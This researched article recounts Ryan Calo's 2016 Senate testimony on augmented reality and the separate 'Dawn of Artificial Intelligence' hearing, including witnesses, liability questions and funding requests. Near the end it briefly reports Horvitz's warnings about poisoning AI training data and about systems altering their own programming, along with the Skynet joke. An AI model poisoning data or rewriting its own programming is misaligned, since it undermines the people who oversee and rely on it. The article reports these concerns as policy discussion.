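# Ryan Calo and the Senate's first artificial intelligence hearing, November 2016

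## Two Senate hearings in November 2016, and the one at which Calo testified

On 30 November 2016 the Senate Subcommittee on Space, Science, and Competitiveness held a hearing on artificial intelligence (AI) titled "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence". Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chaired it. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, did not testify. The Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2016), the official summary of each day's business in Congress, lists four witnesses: Steve Chien of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Andrew Moore of Carnegie Mellon University and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Calo had testified two weeks earlier, on 16 November, before the subcommittee's parent body, the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (the Senate Commerce Committee). That hearing was about augmented reality (AR), which overlays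 digital information on a user's view of the physical world in real time.

Calo works on the law of new technologies, chiefly privacy, robotics and AI. In 2016 he held an endowed assistant professorship at the university's law school and was a faculty co-director of its Tech Policy Lab, which he had helped to found in 2013. Before that he directed research on privacy and robotics at Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society. He has testified to the Senate four times:

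- on 20 March 2013, to the Judiciary Committee, about drones, policing and privacy
- on 16 November 2016, to the Commerce Committee, about augmented reality
- on 9 April 2020, to the Commerce Committee, about using big data against the coronavirus
- on 11 July 2024, to the Commerce Committee, about privacy and AI

Only the 2024 hearing had AI in its title, and it took place more than seven years after Cruz's.

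### Who testified on 30 November

The Digest is the strongest evidence here because its entry was written after the event. It records that the subcommittee "concluded a hearing" after receiving testimony from the four people on the list. The Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2016) for 16 November has an entry of the same form for the augmented reality hearing, which names Calo and four others.

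Two more official documents each list five names for the AI hearing, and Calo's is not among them. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Announces First Artificial Intelligence Hearing* (2016), issued on 22 November, lists Horvitz, Moore, Brockman, Chien and Andrew Futreal, a professor of genomic medicine at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas. The Office of Sen. Ted Cruz's *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, a press release from the day of the hearing, lists the same five.

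Futreal almost certainly did not speak, though he submitted written testimony for the record. In *Testimony of Dr. Andy Futreal*, Futreal (2016) thanked the members for the chance to testify "before you today" and offered to answer questions. Witnesses write these statements beforehand, so the wording shows only that he expected to come. The committee had announced that its witness list was "subject to change", and Cruz's office wrote that the senator had "invited" five witnesses, which would be true whether or not all five came.

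Accounts from people who followed the hearing also suggest that Futreal did not testify. The Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents computing research departments and laboratories, published *Senate Committee Examines the "Dawn of Artificial Intelligence"* that day. It lists four people "appearing at the hearing", and Futreal is not one of them. CRA was unlikely to get this wrong, because Moore sat on its government affairs committee and Horvitz had served on the council of its Computing Community Consortium. Route Fifty (2016), a news site for state and local officials, counted "four prominent voices". The Register's *American supremacy, space, liability, funding, openness* (2016) quoted only Moore, Brockman, Chien and Horvitz from the panel. None of these accounts explains Futreal's absence.

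The conclusion that Calo did not testify at the AI hearing rests on the Digest, the announcement, Cruz's release, CRA's account and the two press reports, which all agree on this point. It does not draw on the official record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *The dawn of artificial intelligence*, which the Government Publishing Office printed in 2017. Calo could still have submitted a written statement, since senators may enter letters and statements from people who did not attend, and a list of witnesses would not show them. Nothing in these documents suggests that he did.

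### The two hearings side by side

The two hearings are easy to confuse. Both took place on a Wednesday afternoon, two weeks apart, in the same room and under the same parent committee. The organisers of each presented it as the first of its kind in Congress.

| | Augmented reality hearing | AI hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Title | "Exploring Augmented Reality" | "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence" |
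| Date and scheduled time | 16 November 2016, 3:00 p.m. | 30 November 2016, 2:30 p.m. |
| Body | Full Senate Commerce Committee | Its Subcommittee on Space, Science, and Competitiveness |
| Chair | John Thune (Republican, South Dakota) | Ted Cruz (Republican, Texas) |
| Senior Democrat | Bill Nelson (Florida) | Gary Peters (Michigan) |
| Room | Russell Senate Office Building, 253 | Russell Senate Office Building, 253 |
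| Witnesses who testified | Brian Blau, Ryan Calo, John Hanke, Brian Mullins, Stanley Pierre-Louis | Greg Brockman, Steve Chien, Eric Horvitz, Andrew Moore |

Even descriptions from the time do not clearly distinguish the committee from the subcommittee that held the AI hearing. The Congressional Record's *Authority for Committees to Meet* (2016) shows the Senate authorising the full Commerce Committee to meet on 30 November "to conduct a Subcommittee hearing". The Register described it only as a Commerce Committee hearing chaired by Cruz.

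Some senators took part in both hearings. Thune, who presided over the augmented reality hearing on 16 November, also attended the AI hearing, which Cruz chaired, and asked Moore how the country could win what Moore had called a "talent war". Peters attended the augmented reality hearing and was the senior Democrat at the AI hearing. Of the two, Calo testified only at the augmented reality hearing, which Cruz, though a member of the full committee, apparently did not attend. *Exploring Augmented Reality* (2017), the Senate Commerce Committee's printed record of that hearing, lists eleven senators present, but not Cruz.

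Calo was the only academic at the augmented reality hearing. Blau analysed the market for Gartner, a research and advisory company; Hanke ran Niantic, the developer of the mobile game Pokémon GO; Mullins ran DAQRI, which made an augmented reality helmet for industry; and Pierre-Louis was general counsel of the Entertainment Software Association, a trade body. The AI panel, which included a scientist from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, leaned more towards research, which suited the subcommittee. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's archived page *Space, Science, and Competitiveness*, the subcommittee's remit covered research policy, technical standards and civil space policy, and it oversaw NASA and the National Science Foundation. Its previous hearing, in July 2016, had been about NASA.

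### Was it the first hearing on AI?

Sources differed in how strongly they claimed that the hearing was the first on artificial intelligence. Cruz made the strongest claim in his opening remarks, saying, "This is the first congressional hearing on artificial intelligence." The text of his office's release was more careful than its headline, calling the hearing Congress's first "focused solely" on the subject. The Register said only that it was the Senate's first. Route Fifty wrote that it was "billed as" the first, and CRA reported that Cruz "thought" it was.

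Congress had been taking evidence on related subjects for six decades. On 25 May 2016, six months before Cruz's hearing, Adam Keiper, the editor of the journal *The New Atlantis*, spoke at a session on robots and automation held by the Joint Economic Committee, which draws its members from both chambers. His *Testimony Presented to the Joint Economic Committee* (2016) reminded members that one of the committee's own subcommittees had held a two-week hearing on automation and technological change in October 1955. The committee's *The Transformative Impact of Robots and Automation* (2016) also lists Andrew McAfee of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Harry Holzer of Georgetown University on the panel. Machine learning, the technique behind most of the recent progress in AI, was part of the discussion around that hearing. The committee's short paper on automation, *Domo Arigato, Mr.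 Roboto*, describes new robots that use it to "think" for themselves.

On 14 September 2016, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's subcommittee on commerce, manufacturing and trade examined advanced robotics in *The Disrupter Series* (2016). On 16 November, the day Calo testified about augmented reality, a Senate appropriations subcommittee heard from Mark Rosekind, the head of the federal road safety agency, and three other witnesses about self-driving vehicles.

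The self-driving hearing complicates Cruz's spoken version. In the same opening remarks, he named self-driving cars among the breakthroughs that had brought AI "from mere concept to reality". If self-driving cars count as AI, senators had already held a hearing on one kind of AI two weeks earlier. Thune also mentioned on 16 November that the Commerce Committee had already held a hearing on autonomous vehicles.

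These cases don't contradict the claim from Cruz's office, since those hearings dealt with robots, vehicles or jobs and none took AI as its whole subject. But Cruz said AI as a concept was 60 years old, so the claim covers decades of hearings, and a single earlier one on AI alone would disprove it. The 1980s would be a sensible place to look, because companies were then selling "expert systems", programs that apply rules gathered from human specialists. Cruz's office cited no search that would rule out such a hearing, so the evidence supports little more than calling his "the first hearing devoted to AI, according to its chairman's office".

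### What a hearing can decide

Neither hearing could make law or policy. At a congressional hearing, members take testimony and ask questions. Committees change and approve legislation at a separate meeting called a markup, where members go through the text of a bill, vote on amendments and then vote on whether to "report" it, meaning to send it to the full chamber. For example, the Digest for 16 November records that the House Judiciary Committee held a markup that day on a bill to fund a human trafficking hotline and ordered it reported without amendment. The entry for the augmented reality hearing lists only the topic and the witnesses' names.

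Some hearings examine particular bills, as when a House subcommittee on federal lands took testimony on three on 30 November, but the Digest lists none for either the augmented reality hearing or the AI hearing. The committee had announced the AI hearing as a "broad overview of the state of artificial intelligence", and Cruz said there that Congress and the subcommittee had to "begin to learn" what the technology would mean. A witness's recommendations at such a hearing are not binding. A senator may take one up in a bill, press an agency about it, or do nothing.

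The public record of the hearing includes more from Calo than his spoken remarks. Thune asked each member of the augmented reality panel to speak for no more than about five minutes. In the printed volume, Calo's remarks are followed by his prepared statement, which runs from page 27 to around page 40. An appendix contains the written answers he gave afterwards to questions from Senator Marco Rubio, a Florida Republican, and Senator Joe Manchin, a West Virginia Democrat.

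## What Calo told the Senate about augmented reality

Calo's testimony was short, and most of it was questions and general advice. He told the committee that augmented reality could train workers and help people with disabilities, but that it also raised new problems that companies and policymakers had to address. He asked whether constant recording would give hackers, companies and the government a view into bedrooms and boardrooms, whether information laid over a user's surroundings could endanger the user, and whether an interviewer who sees everything about a job applicant in real time could end up breaking discrimination law.

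His prepared statement takes up little more than a page of the Senate Commerce Committee's printed record. Its only recommendation is that industry design products with these questions in mind. He attached a more detailed white paper, the Tech Policy Lab's *Augmented Reality* (2015). Nine people from law, computer science and information science contributed to it, and they refined their analysis with panels of people from outside the technology mainstream. The recommendations Calo read to the senators were therefore the group's, not his alone, and were more than a year old.

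### Five recommendations

Calo called the recommendations "very broad in nature". With the reasons that he and the lab gave, they were:

1. Do not write law for one fixed form of the technology. AR was advancing quickly, and Calo said that earlier measures had gone out of date because they assumed a technology would stay the same. He said he could point to many examples but named none.
2. Model threats, which means working out in advance who might attack a system and how. Attackers succeed by doing things that designers did not expect, so designers should not begin by assuming that "no one would ever do that".
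3. Have policymakers and designers work together. An engineer may not see the legal consequences of a design choice. Policymakers need an accurate picture of the technology to decide well, and that includes deciding to do nothing.
4. Consult diverse users. A person who relies on a device that vibrates when obstacles approach could be in danger if it suddenly stopped. AR could give young people in prison hands-on lessons, but it could also show their criminal records to neighbours and landlords.
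5. Admit trade-offs. Long-term storage and processing on remote servers may make a system faster, at a cost to privacy and free speech. Opening a system to outside developers may encourage innovation and also let in malicious apps.

The Tech Policy Lab described these recommendations as "conditional", meaning that policymakers could use them whatever values they held. This makes them easy to accept but limits how much they help with decisions. A senator who follows the fifth recommendation will know that better performance may mean less privacy, but will still have to decide how much privacy to give up.

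Threat modelling received the most attention at the hearing. Senator Bill Nelson asked whether a hacker could make a pilot using AR see a flock of birds about to come through the windshield. Brian Mullins of DAQRI, the helmet maker, said this would be possible as the technology improved. Calo replied that an attack could be much simpler, such as hiding a stop sign from a driver. He said companies had a duty to do threat modelling "when bones instead of bits are on the line".

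### Collection and display

The Tech Policy Lab divided AR's legal problems into those raised by what a device records about the people and places around its user (collection) and those raised by what it shows the user (display).

The main problem with collection is that American privacy law often protects people only where they have an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. If many people wear glasses that are always recording, everyone may come to expect less privacy, and the law would protect less of it. The lab thought courts might instead reconsider whether the reasonable-expectation test was still useful.

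Under the third-party doctrine, people have a weaker claim to privacy in information they willingly give to someone else, such as their bank. An AR system could send a record of nearly everything its user does to a company's servers, which would make it easier for the government to learn about that person's daily life.

But strict limits on recording would have drawbacks too. A growing number of courts were recognising a right to record as part of free speech, depending on where the recording took place and who was in it. The lab worried that the government might block AR devices, which would weaken a tool for holding officials to account. Recording everything would also capture copyrighted work. Some of that copying might count as "fair use", but fair use is a defence, so a designer would find out whether it applied only after being sued.

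The severity of these problems depends on the system's design. John Hanke of Niantic told the committee that the camera images shown behind *Pokémon GO*'s creatures never reached his company's servers. If so, the third-party doctrine would not apply to those images, though it could still apply to the location data the game stored.

The lab listed negligence, product liability, "digital assault" and discrimination as issues with displaying information. Its example of discrimination involved a place where employers may not consider an applicant's arrest record or marital status. An AR system that automatically showed an interviewer the applicant's criminal record or dating profile would cause problems there, even if the interviewer had not asked for the information.

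Calo illustrated digital assault with a story about his colleague Tadayoshi Kohno, a computer scientist who co-directed the lab. Kohno was using a running app when he saw what looked like a spider on his phone. He threw the phone to the ground and broke it. The spider was an advertisement for an exterminator. In American tort law, which covers civil wrongs, a person can be liable for deliberately making someone fear immediate physical harm, even when no harm is possible. Calo said the advertisement struck him as "an awful lot like kind of a digital assault".

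The story involved an ordinary phone screen, so it shows that a realistic image can frighten someone, not that AR had already caused such harm. Legal scholars soon asked how the law might treat more serious cases, such as someone using strobe lighting in virtual or augmented reality to trigger seizures in people with epilepsy (Lemley and Volokh 2017).

### The stop sign and the mushroom guide

The lab's example of negligence also involves a stop sign, but no hacker. An advertisement on a car's windshield display covers the sign, and the driver fails to stop and hits someone. Nobody meant any harm, so the injured person would probably sue for negligence, the failure to take reasonable care.

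The Tech Policy Lab named three possible defendants: the user, the manufacturer of the AR system and the developer of the app. The driver may have relied too much on the display, the manufacturer could have stopped apps from drawing over road signs, and the developer put an advertisement where it could cover a sign. Courts could decide such a case under existing law, but a company would struggle to predict how much of the blame it would bear. The example was plausible in 2016, when Mullins said that hundreds of thousands of vehicles on the road already had DAQRI's AR technology.

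Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, asked Hanke a similar question about distracted driving, and Calo took no part in the exchange. Blumenthal said that crashes involving distracted driving had killed more than 3,000 people in 2014, and asked why *Pokémon GO* was not "unsafe at any speed". Hanke answered that players could not catch Pokémon while moving faster than a person could walk or run. The app could measure speed but could not tell a driver from a passenger or a cyclist. When Blumenthal suggested disabling the app at any speed, Hanke called that a step too far and said that distracted driving was partly a matter of personal responsibility.

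The Verge's *What Does Congress Want From Smart Helmets, HoloLens, and Pokemon Go?* pointed out that the game is almost entirely about walking, so Blumenthal's suggestion would more or less have shut it down. The exchange still raised the same issue as the stop sign, which was how to divide responsibility between the user and the company that designed the product. Blumenthal said he would send further questions in writing, but the printed record contains none from him to Calo.

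Product liability, a maker's or seller's responsibility for harm done by a defective product, is less settled. It can be strict, meaning the injured person does not have to prove carelessness, but courts do not generally treat information as a product. The lab's example was a book about edible mushrooms, and its bibliography cites *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a decision by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. According to LSD.law's case summary, the plaintiffs fell ill after using *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to identify what they ate. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product for strict liability and that the publisher had no duty to check their accuracy.

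Suppose a pair of AR glasses puts the word "edible" over a mushroom. It may be the same mistake as the book's, and the wearer may become just as ill. But a reader has to compare the book's picture with the mushroom and decide whether they match, while the glasses make that comparison and show the wearer the result at the moment of picking. The lab argued that because AR blends information with everyday activity and can cause physical harm, courts might recognise a new kind of product liability for cases where information and physical objects meet.

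This was a prediction, and the white paper cites no court decision about an AR display. A court could reasonably decide that the glasses worked properly and that the label was only information, which would put the maker of the glasses in the same position as the publisher.

### Security researchers and Section 230

Calo's most specific request was that the government make it "absolutely crystal clear" to security researchers that they could examine AR products. Senator Gary Peters had asked Hanke what Niantic had learned from the many cyberattacks on its game. Calo added that outside researchers also find flaws, but that they worry about being sued or prosecuted for looking. He cited both the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which is the main federal law against hacking, and the part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, including software.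 He did not say whether such a clarification would require a new statute.

The request follows from the argument for threat modelling, since outsiders may think of attacks that a company's own staff would miss, but it is harder to reconcile with what Hanke wanted. Hanke described a "Wild West" in which companies fought off attackers without a sheriff, and his prepared statement called for a review of the laws protecting companies' systems from unauthorised use. A law broad enough to stop those attackers could also apply to the researchers Calo was worried about, unless it made an exception for them.

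Calo's other main argument was that settling who is liable can help a new industry. When Thune asked why America led in AR and how it could stay ahead, Calo pointed to the history of the internet, crediting the military, the universities, and then Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that protects online platforms from liability for most of what their users post. He said platforms could stay open to all kinds of contributions because they did not have to fear lawsuits over their users' behaviour. He believed that "getting that right first" gave the United States an enormous competitive advantage.

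In his written answer to Senator Marco Rubio, Calo suggested that hardware companies such as Magic Leap, a Florida AR company, might need similar immunity if they opened their devices to outside developers. He had already proposed immunity for robot makers in a 2009 post for Stanford CIS, where he then worked, and he wrote there that it was no coincidence that the biggest web companies were American.

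*Open Robotics* (Calo, 2011) set out the reasoning in full. A closed robot, such as a robotic vacuum cleaner, does one job and runs only its maker's software, while an open robot has no set function and can run software written by other people. Calo expected open robots to bring faster innovation, as open computers had, but he feared that lawsuits would drive investors away from them. Computers had largely avoided this problem because they seldom injure anyone directly. When a robot injures someone, a jury might not be able to tell whether the hardware, the software or the owner was at fault. Calo proposed that Congress protect the makers of open robots from suits over what consumers did with them, as it already protected gun makers and websites. He called this a "tentative compromise" that would ease the pressure on the industry until standards or other solutions emerged.

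The historical part of this argument is plausible but has little support. Calo told the committee that Section 230 was only one reason for American dominance, and he did not compare the United States with countries that had no such law. His own work also reveals a weakness in the analogy, since AR, like a robot, can lead directly to physical injury. If Congress gave headset and display makers this immunity, the person hit by the driver who missed the stop sign might be able to sue only the driver and the app's developer. The manufacturer would also have less reason to stop apps from covering road signs.

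Section 230 did not settle the matter either. The Cato Institute (2021), a libertarian think tank that supports the law, observed that people increasingly saw it as special protection for industry. Some plaintiffs were trying to get around the law by arguing that the platforms' design was itself negligent.

### Was existing law enough?

Stanley Pierre-Louis of the Entertainment Software Association, the video game industry's trade body, told the committee that federal privacy and data security laws had been strong enough to protect consumers and flexible enough to let companies innovate. He added that the states had plenty of law on negligence, privacy and product liability. He gave the example of the early web, when the Federal Trade Commission issued guidance on how its existing disclosure rules applied online and Congress did not have to amend the commission's statute.

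Pierre-Louis was right about cases like the stop sign, which negligence law can handle, but privacy is a harder case for him. In *Augmented Reality*, a lawyer's account of the hearing written the next day, Bedat (2016) noted that no federal law covered the collection of biometric data, such as the face scans that glasses would need to identify a stranger. Only Illinois and Texas had passed such laws.

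Pierre-Louis and Calo agreed about free speech. Pierre-Louis relied on *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, a 2011 decision in which the Supreme Court gave video games the same First Amendment protection as books, plays and films. Calo also cited it to Rubio and wrote that AR should have full constitutional protection. They disagreed about what AR is. Pierre-Louis described AR technologies as "advanced content delivery systems", which would make them similar to the mushroom guide, while Calo wrote that AR "is a product and it needs to be safe for its intended use".

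The senators warned against regulating too early. Thune said the government should avoid "jumping in too soon with a heavy-handed regulatory approach". Senator Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, complained that drone rules had driven innovation abroad and joked that similar rules would have kept the Wright brothers' industry from getting off the ground. He had read the lab's white paper and told Calo that he appreciated it, but he hoped that fear of the worst case would not lead Congress to over-regulate. That concern counts against writing worst cases into law before anyone knows how likely they are, but it is compatible with threat modelling, in which designers imagine the worst case so that they can build against it.

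Calo largely agreed with them. "I believe regulating AR at this early stage would be unwise," he wrote to Rubio, adding that he knew of no regulations specific to AR and expected none soon. But MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, contrasted the other witnesses' calls for restraint with his view that clearer rules on liability and privacy can help a technology flourish.

In his answer to Rubio, Calo listed several ways to help besides immunity. Privacy and consumer protection laws could reassure people that new products were safe to try. The federal government could override conflicting state laws, buy AR products and pay for basic research. None of this required a new agency, and Calo did not propose one in his oral remarks, prepared statement or written answers to Rubio and Senator Joe Manchin, although he has argued elsewhere for a Federal Robotics Commission.

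## What the witnesses at the artificial intelligence hearing asked for

Cruz opened the hearing by describing AI as a source of economic growth that the United States could lose to other countries. In remarks his office published, he compared AI with the assembly line, aviation and the internet. He cited a 2016 report in which the consulting firm Accenture predicted that AI "could double annual economic growth rates by 2035" and raise labour productivity by up to 40 percent. He also cited the market research firm Forrester, which expected "a greater than 300 percent increase" in AI investment in 2017. He warned that "ceding leadership" to China, Russia and other governments would put the country at a technological disadvantage and could affect national security. He said in one sentence that Congress would need to consider privacy, and his one sentence on workplaces mentioned only the opportunities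 that higher productivity would bring.

The growth forecast had less support than its repetition at the hearing might suggest. Moore (2016) and Brockman both used it in their prepared statements, so they and Cruz were all relying on the same consultancy, Forrester. Moore was the most careful of the three, attributing the forecast to "some economists" and adding that others feared AI would worsen inequality and threaten middle-income jobs. For that warning he cited a news report on another Forrester study, which predicted that AI would eliminate 6% of jobs within five years. Cruz quoted only Forrester's investment forecast.

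### Skills, research money and contests

Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon and a former Google vice president, mostly talked about the workforce. He said the country needed to train "a million of the nation's high schoolers" for the industry, CRA reported, and to retrain technologists who had fallen behind on AI.

In his prepared statement, Moore explained why AI experts were scarce. He estimated that a graduate with expert AI training added $5 million to $10 million to a company's bottom line, so companies could outbid universities for the professors who trained those graduates. If too many professors left, the supply of graduates would dry up. Route Fifty reported that government agencies were also being outbid for AI experts. Moore suggested "star grants", multi-year awards to keep the top 100 researchers in universities, as well as more graduate fellowships and continued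 efforts to attract talent from abroad.

Star grants could keep a professor in place within a year or so, but they would reach only 100 people. High-school students would need many more years of study before they could do the expert work Moore described. He did not estimate the cost of either proposal in his statement.

Moore also wanted research into what he called a science of safety, dependability and trust, because the usual methods of verifying software do not fully apply to systems that keep learning. He promoted the Open Knowledge Network, a proposed public store of machine-readable data and facts from science, business and medicine. He compared it to the early internet, which connected computer networks that previously could not work together.

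Brockman was co-founder and chief technology officer of OpenAI, then a non-profit research company chaired by Sam Altman and Elon Musk. He wanted the United States to compete on applications but cooperate on basic research. This was hard to reconcile with Cruz's worry about China, since Chinese companies can read published research too. Brockman argued that whoever invents a technique is usually the first to use it, because they already have the equipment and expertise. Google's subsidiary DeepMind, for example, had published the methods it used to play Atari video games, but not the details of how it used them to make Google's data centres more efficient. He added that openness had drawn researchers to the United States, including many of the Canadian scientists who helped start the AI boom.

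Brockman overstated how open the industry was when he wrote that its labs were "publishing everything they discover". The Register pointed out that Apple had published no papers, and that no papers explained how IBM's Watson or Microsoft's Cortana worked.

Brockman first asked Congress to maintain or increase funding for basic AI research. The government had put about $1.1 billion into unclassified AI-related technology in 2015. He cited Jason Furman, chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, for evidence that the best level of spending on basic research was two to four times the actual level. That estimate covered basic research in general, so it does not establish how much AI research should get.

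Brockman also asked for more public contests. In 2004 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a race for self-driving cars over a 150-mile desert course, and the best car covered seven miles. Three years later, six of eleven teams finished a DARPA course that imitated city driving. He thought contests gave researchers a goal and lawmakers a way to tell real progress from hype. He wanted new contests for robots, personal assistants and language understanding, because a fixed set of test data is a poor measure of a system whose actions change its surroundings.

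In *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2016) paid more attention to how people and AI systems would work together. Horvitz, who ran Microsoft's research laboratory in Redmond, Washington, wanted systems that complement people's abilities. One of his examples was hospital readmissions. About 20% of the Medicare patients hospitalised in 2004 were readmitted within 30 days, and readmissions cost an estimated $17.4 billion that year. A model trained on hospital records could identify the patients most at risk so that staff could give them extra care.

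Horvitz argued that AI systems would have to explain their reasoning for people to trust them. He thought this was especially important when control passes between a machine and a person, as when a self-driving car returns control to its driver. He also warned of "machine learning attacks", in which someone slips false or biased examples into the data a system learns from. The defences he proposed included encryption, monitoring, and designs that fail safely.

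Chien argued for research that has no commercial backer. In remarks quoted by The Register, he said AI was needed to explore "the nooks and crannies of the Solar System" but there was "no clear financial motive" for doing so. Moore's statement includes an example of what AI might do in space, in which a group of satellites that has lost contact with the ground has to work out for itself what to observe.

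All four witnesses wanted the government to spend more on AI research. Chien had the simplest case, because if nobody can make money from exploring the moons of Jupiter, it will happen only with public funding. Moore and Brockman wanted public money for a field where companies were already spending heavily, so they had to show that companies would neglect something important. Their best evidence was that companies were hiring professors away from universities, which left fewer people to teach the students the whole industry would later need. Moore and Chien also worked for institutions that relied on federal research money, which is a reason to check their claims but not to reject them.

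### Regulation, law and expertise in government

The witnesses' discussion of regulation was mostly about how to keep it from slowing AI down. Moore called for "new regulatory paradigms" and warned that without progress on regulation, AI would stagnate or American inventions would "take root abroad". He wanted governments to try out rules in experiments and test beds, and to buy AI products. He also wanted the states involved, partly because they could experiment with different approaches.

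Horvitz proposed that governments, companies and civil society start with guidelines and best practices. More formal industry standards might follow as people gained experience, provided they did "not impede innovation". He also wanted policy to protect privacy "without limiting innovation", but this doesn't address cases where the two conflict. If a hospital needs consent to share patient records, there will be less data for training models, and lawmakers have to decide whether the privacy is worth that loss. Horvitz hoped that techniques for analysing data without revealing identities would ease this conflict, and he asked governments to encourage them.

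On liability, Horvitz told the senators that "things are unsettled in this space". The Tech Policy Lab had raised the same problem with its example of a hidden stop sign, and had named the possible defendants. Horvitz recommended research on AI's overlap with law, policy, psychology, economics and ethics, which might eventually settle the question of liability.

Brockman came closest to asking for expertise inside government. He wanted the government to monitor the whole field, forecast its progress and predict when important applications would arrive. He supported a recommendation in the White House report that a group of federal officials working on AI meet regularly with industry. Companies would learn what to track and could supply the "telemetry needed to calibrate policy responses". He also backed the report's call for a federal workforce with diverse perspectives on AI, and suggested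 grants to bring experts in fields such as law, agriculture and philosophy into AI research.

Officials would have learned more about the technology this way, but mostly from information that companies chose to provide. To check it, the government would need people who could run their own tests, and Moore had just explained why they were hard to hire. Brockman suggested letting researchers on federal grants earn more competitive salaries, which would help universities but not agencies. The timing was also poor, because the hearing took place three weeks after the presidential election, and the administration that had written the report had less than two months left in office.

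CRA and The Register did not report any views from Chien on regulation.

### "What do we do?"

Senator Bill Nelson asked the question that was hardest for the panel to answer. Riley reported in *Congress Wonders What'll Happen When the Robots Take Our Jobs* that Nelson brought up Musk's prediction that robots could take so many jobs that people would depend on the government for a living. "If a whole occupation is suddenly displaced, what do we do?" Nelson asked. He was thinking of the country's truck drivers, who numbered about 1.7 million. Peters also wanted to make sure workers were not left behind.

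Horvitz replied that the country urgently needed to train and retrain its workforce. Moore found it interesting that everyone was so worried about a lack of jobs when too few people were trained in AI. Horvitz cited estimates that more than five million American jobs were unfilled and that manufacturers might be unable to fill as many as two million jobs over the next decade because too few people had the right skills.

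But a programming vacancy does not help a driver who cannot or will not become a programmer, as Nelson pointed out. He told the panel that the country had just come through an election in which job losses were a big topic, and that "maybe truck drivers don't want to be trained to work on a computer". Moore partly answered this in a prepared statement, writing that workers would not need a computer science degree, only the skills to work alongside advanced machines, and that AI could tailor training to each person. This could help a factory worker whose job changes more than a driver whose job disappears. Neither witness proposed support for people whom retraining did not help.

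### Skynet and "idiot savants"

Cruz raised the dangers of AI partly as a joke. "Does anyone know when Skynet goes online?" he asked, according to Route Fifty, referring to the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. He also asked Brockman about Musk's warning that building AI might be "summoning the demon". Musk was then co-chair of OpenAI, Brockman's organisation.

The panel agreed there was no imminent threat. Horvitz said Skynet's abilities were nowhere near possible with current technology. Moore called the AI systems of the day "idiot savants", which could search very well but only within the space people had set for them. Brockman thought general AI, or systems able to handle many kinds of task, could be "ten to a hundred years away", and said it was more useful to work on questions people could already answer.

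The witnesses still took the danger seriously. Horvitz mentioned the question of how to stop systems from changing their own programming, and CRA reported his view that imagining what could go wrong helps people prevent it. Calo had given the committee similar advice about threat modelling for augmented reality. Brockman said the internet's designers had left security until later and its users were still dealing with the consequences. He wanted industry and government to coordinate on safety, security and ethics from the start. He cited as an early example *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a research agenda that OpenAI had worked on with researchers from Google, Stanford and Berkeley.

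These were judgements about the systems of 2016. Moore's description no longer fits the leading systems, which can handle many kinds of task. Brockman's range was too wide to help senators much in deciding how soon to act, though the careful forecasting he asked for would have been one way to narrow it.

### What a lawyer might have asked

None of the five witnesses the Senate Commerce Committee announced was a legal scholar. This was reasonable for a science subcommittee that wanted an overview of the technology, but it affected what the senators heard. In their prepared statements, Moore, Brockman and Horvitz proposed no liability rules or changes to statutes. None of the three discussed what the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, could already do about AI.

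Moore's longest example was research at Carnegie Mellon that used AI to infer people's appearance, background and surroundings from their voices. US Coast Guard investigators had used the method on hoax distress calls, and Moore wrote that its descriptions of the callers and their locations were accurate enough to help significantly. The researchers hoped eventually to build accurate holograms of people from their voices alone.

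Moore presented the voice project only as a success, though he listed privacy among the challenges AI would bring, and his university was starting a programme on ethics, trust and privacy. A lawyer might have asked whether police would need a warrant to analyse a voice this way, whether a court should accept the result as evidence, and how someone the system wrongly described could challenge it.

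Horvitz discussed this kind of problem in more detail. He noted that judges were already using predictive models to help decide whether to release people before trial, and warned that biased data could make those decisions unfair. He recommended research, best practices and openness, which he thought might be especially important in government. He did not say whether defendants should have a right to see how the model worked.

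In a submission to the Senate a year after Cruz's hearing, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2017), an advocacy group in Washington, urged Congress to go beyond best practices and regulate AI techniques. EPIC warned that many organisations were making decisions with opaque techniques they did not understand, and said algorithmic transparency was critical for democratic accountability. It had campaigned for such transparency since 2015, when its president, Marc Rotenberg, called knowledge of the algorithm "a fundamental human right". It had also filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission about a company's secret scoring of athletes.

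EPIC and Horvitz agreed that opaque systems were a problem, but differed over whether the people affected should have to rely on developers to fix it. A right to an explanation would help a defendant only if someone could produce a meaningful one, which Horvitz treated as an open research problem. If EPIC was right that organisations did not understand their own systems, a transparency law might force some to stop using them for important decisions. That could be a good result for bail, but losing a model that accurately predicts which patients will return to hospital would be a serious loss.

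### Leadership first, rules later

Cruz said in his opening that he wanted the United States to stay ahead, and the witnesses' requests fitted that goal. They told him it would take research money and skilled people, and that rules could come later, once the technology and its problems were clearer. CRA reported that the subcommittee was urged many times to support federal investment in basic research, and that senators were interested in removing barriers to innovation. Riley thought jobs had dominated the hearing. The two accounts may differ partly because CRA represents the departments that would receive much of the research money.

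A good argument for this order is that a detailed law written in 2016 would have been based on systems that were soon out of date. Calo had warned the committee against that mistake with augmented reality. The best argument against it is Horvitz's bail example. Those models were already influencing whether people stayed in jail, so the problems had already arrived for the people they assessed. Lawmakers could have set rules for that one use without trying to regulate AI in general.

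The committee returned to the subject on 12 December 2017, when a different subcommittee, on communications, technology, innovation and the internet, held a hearing on machine learning. The title of the printed record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Digital Decision-Making* (2019), emphasizes what people were using AI for, while Cruz's title was about AI's arrival. EPIC sent its warning before this hearing.

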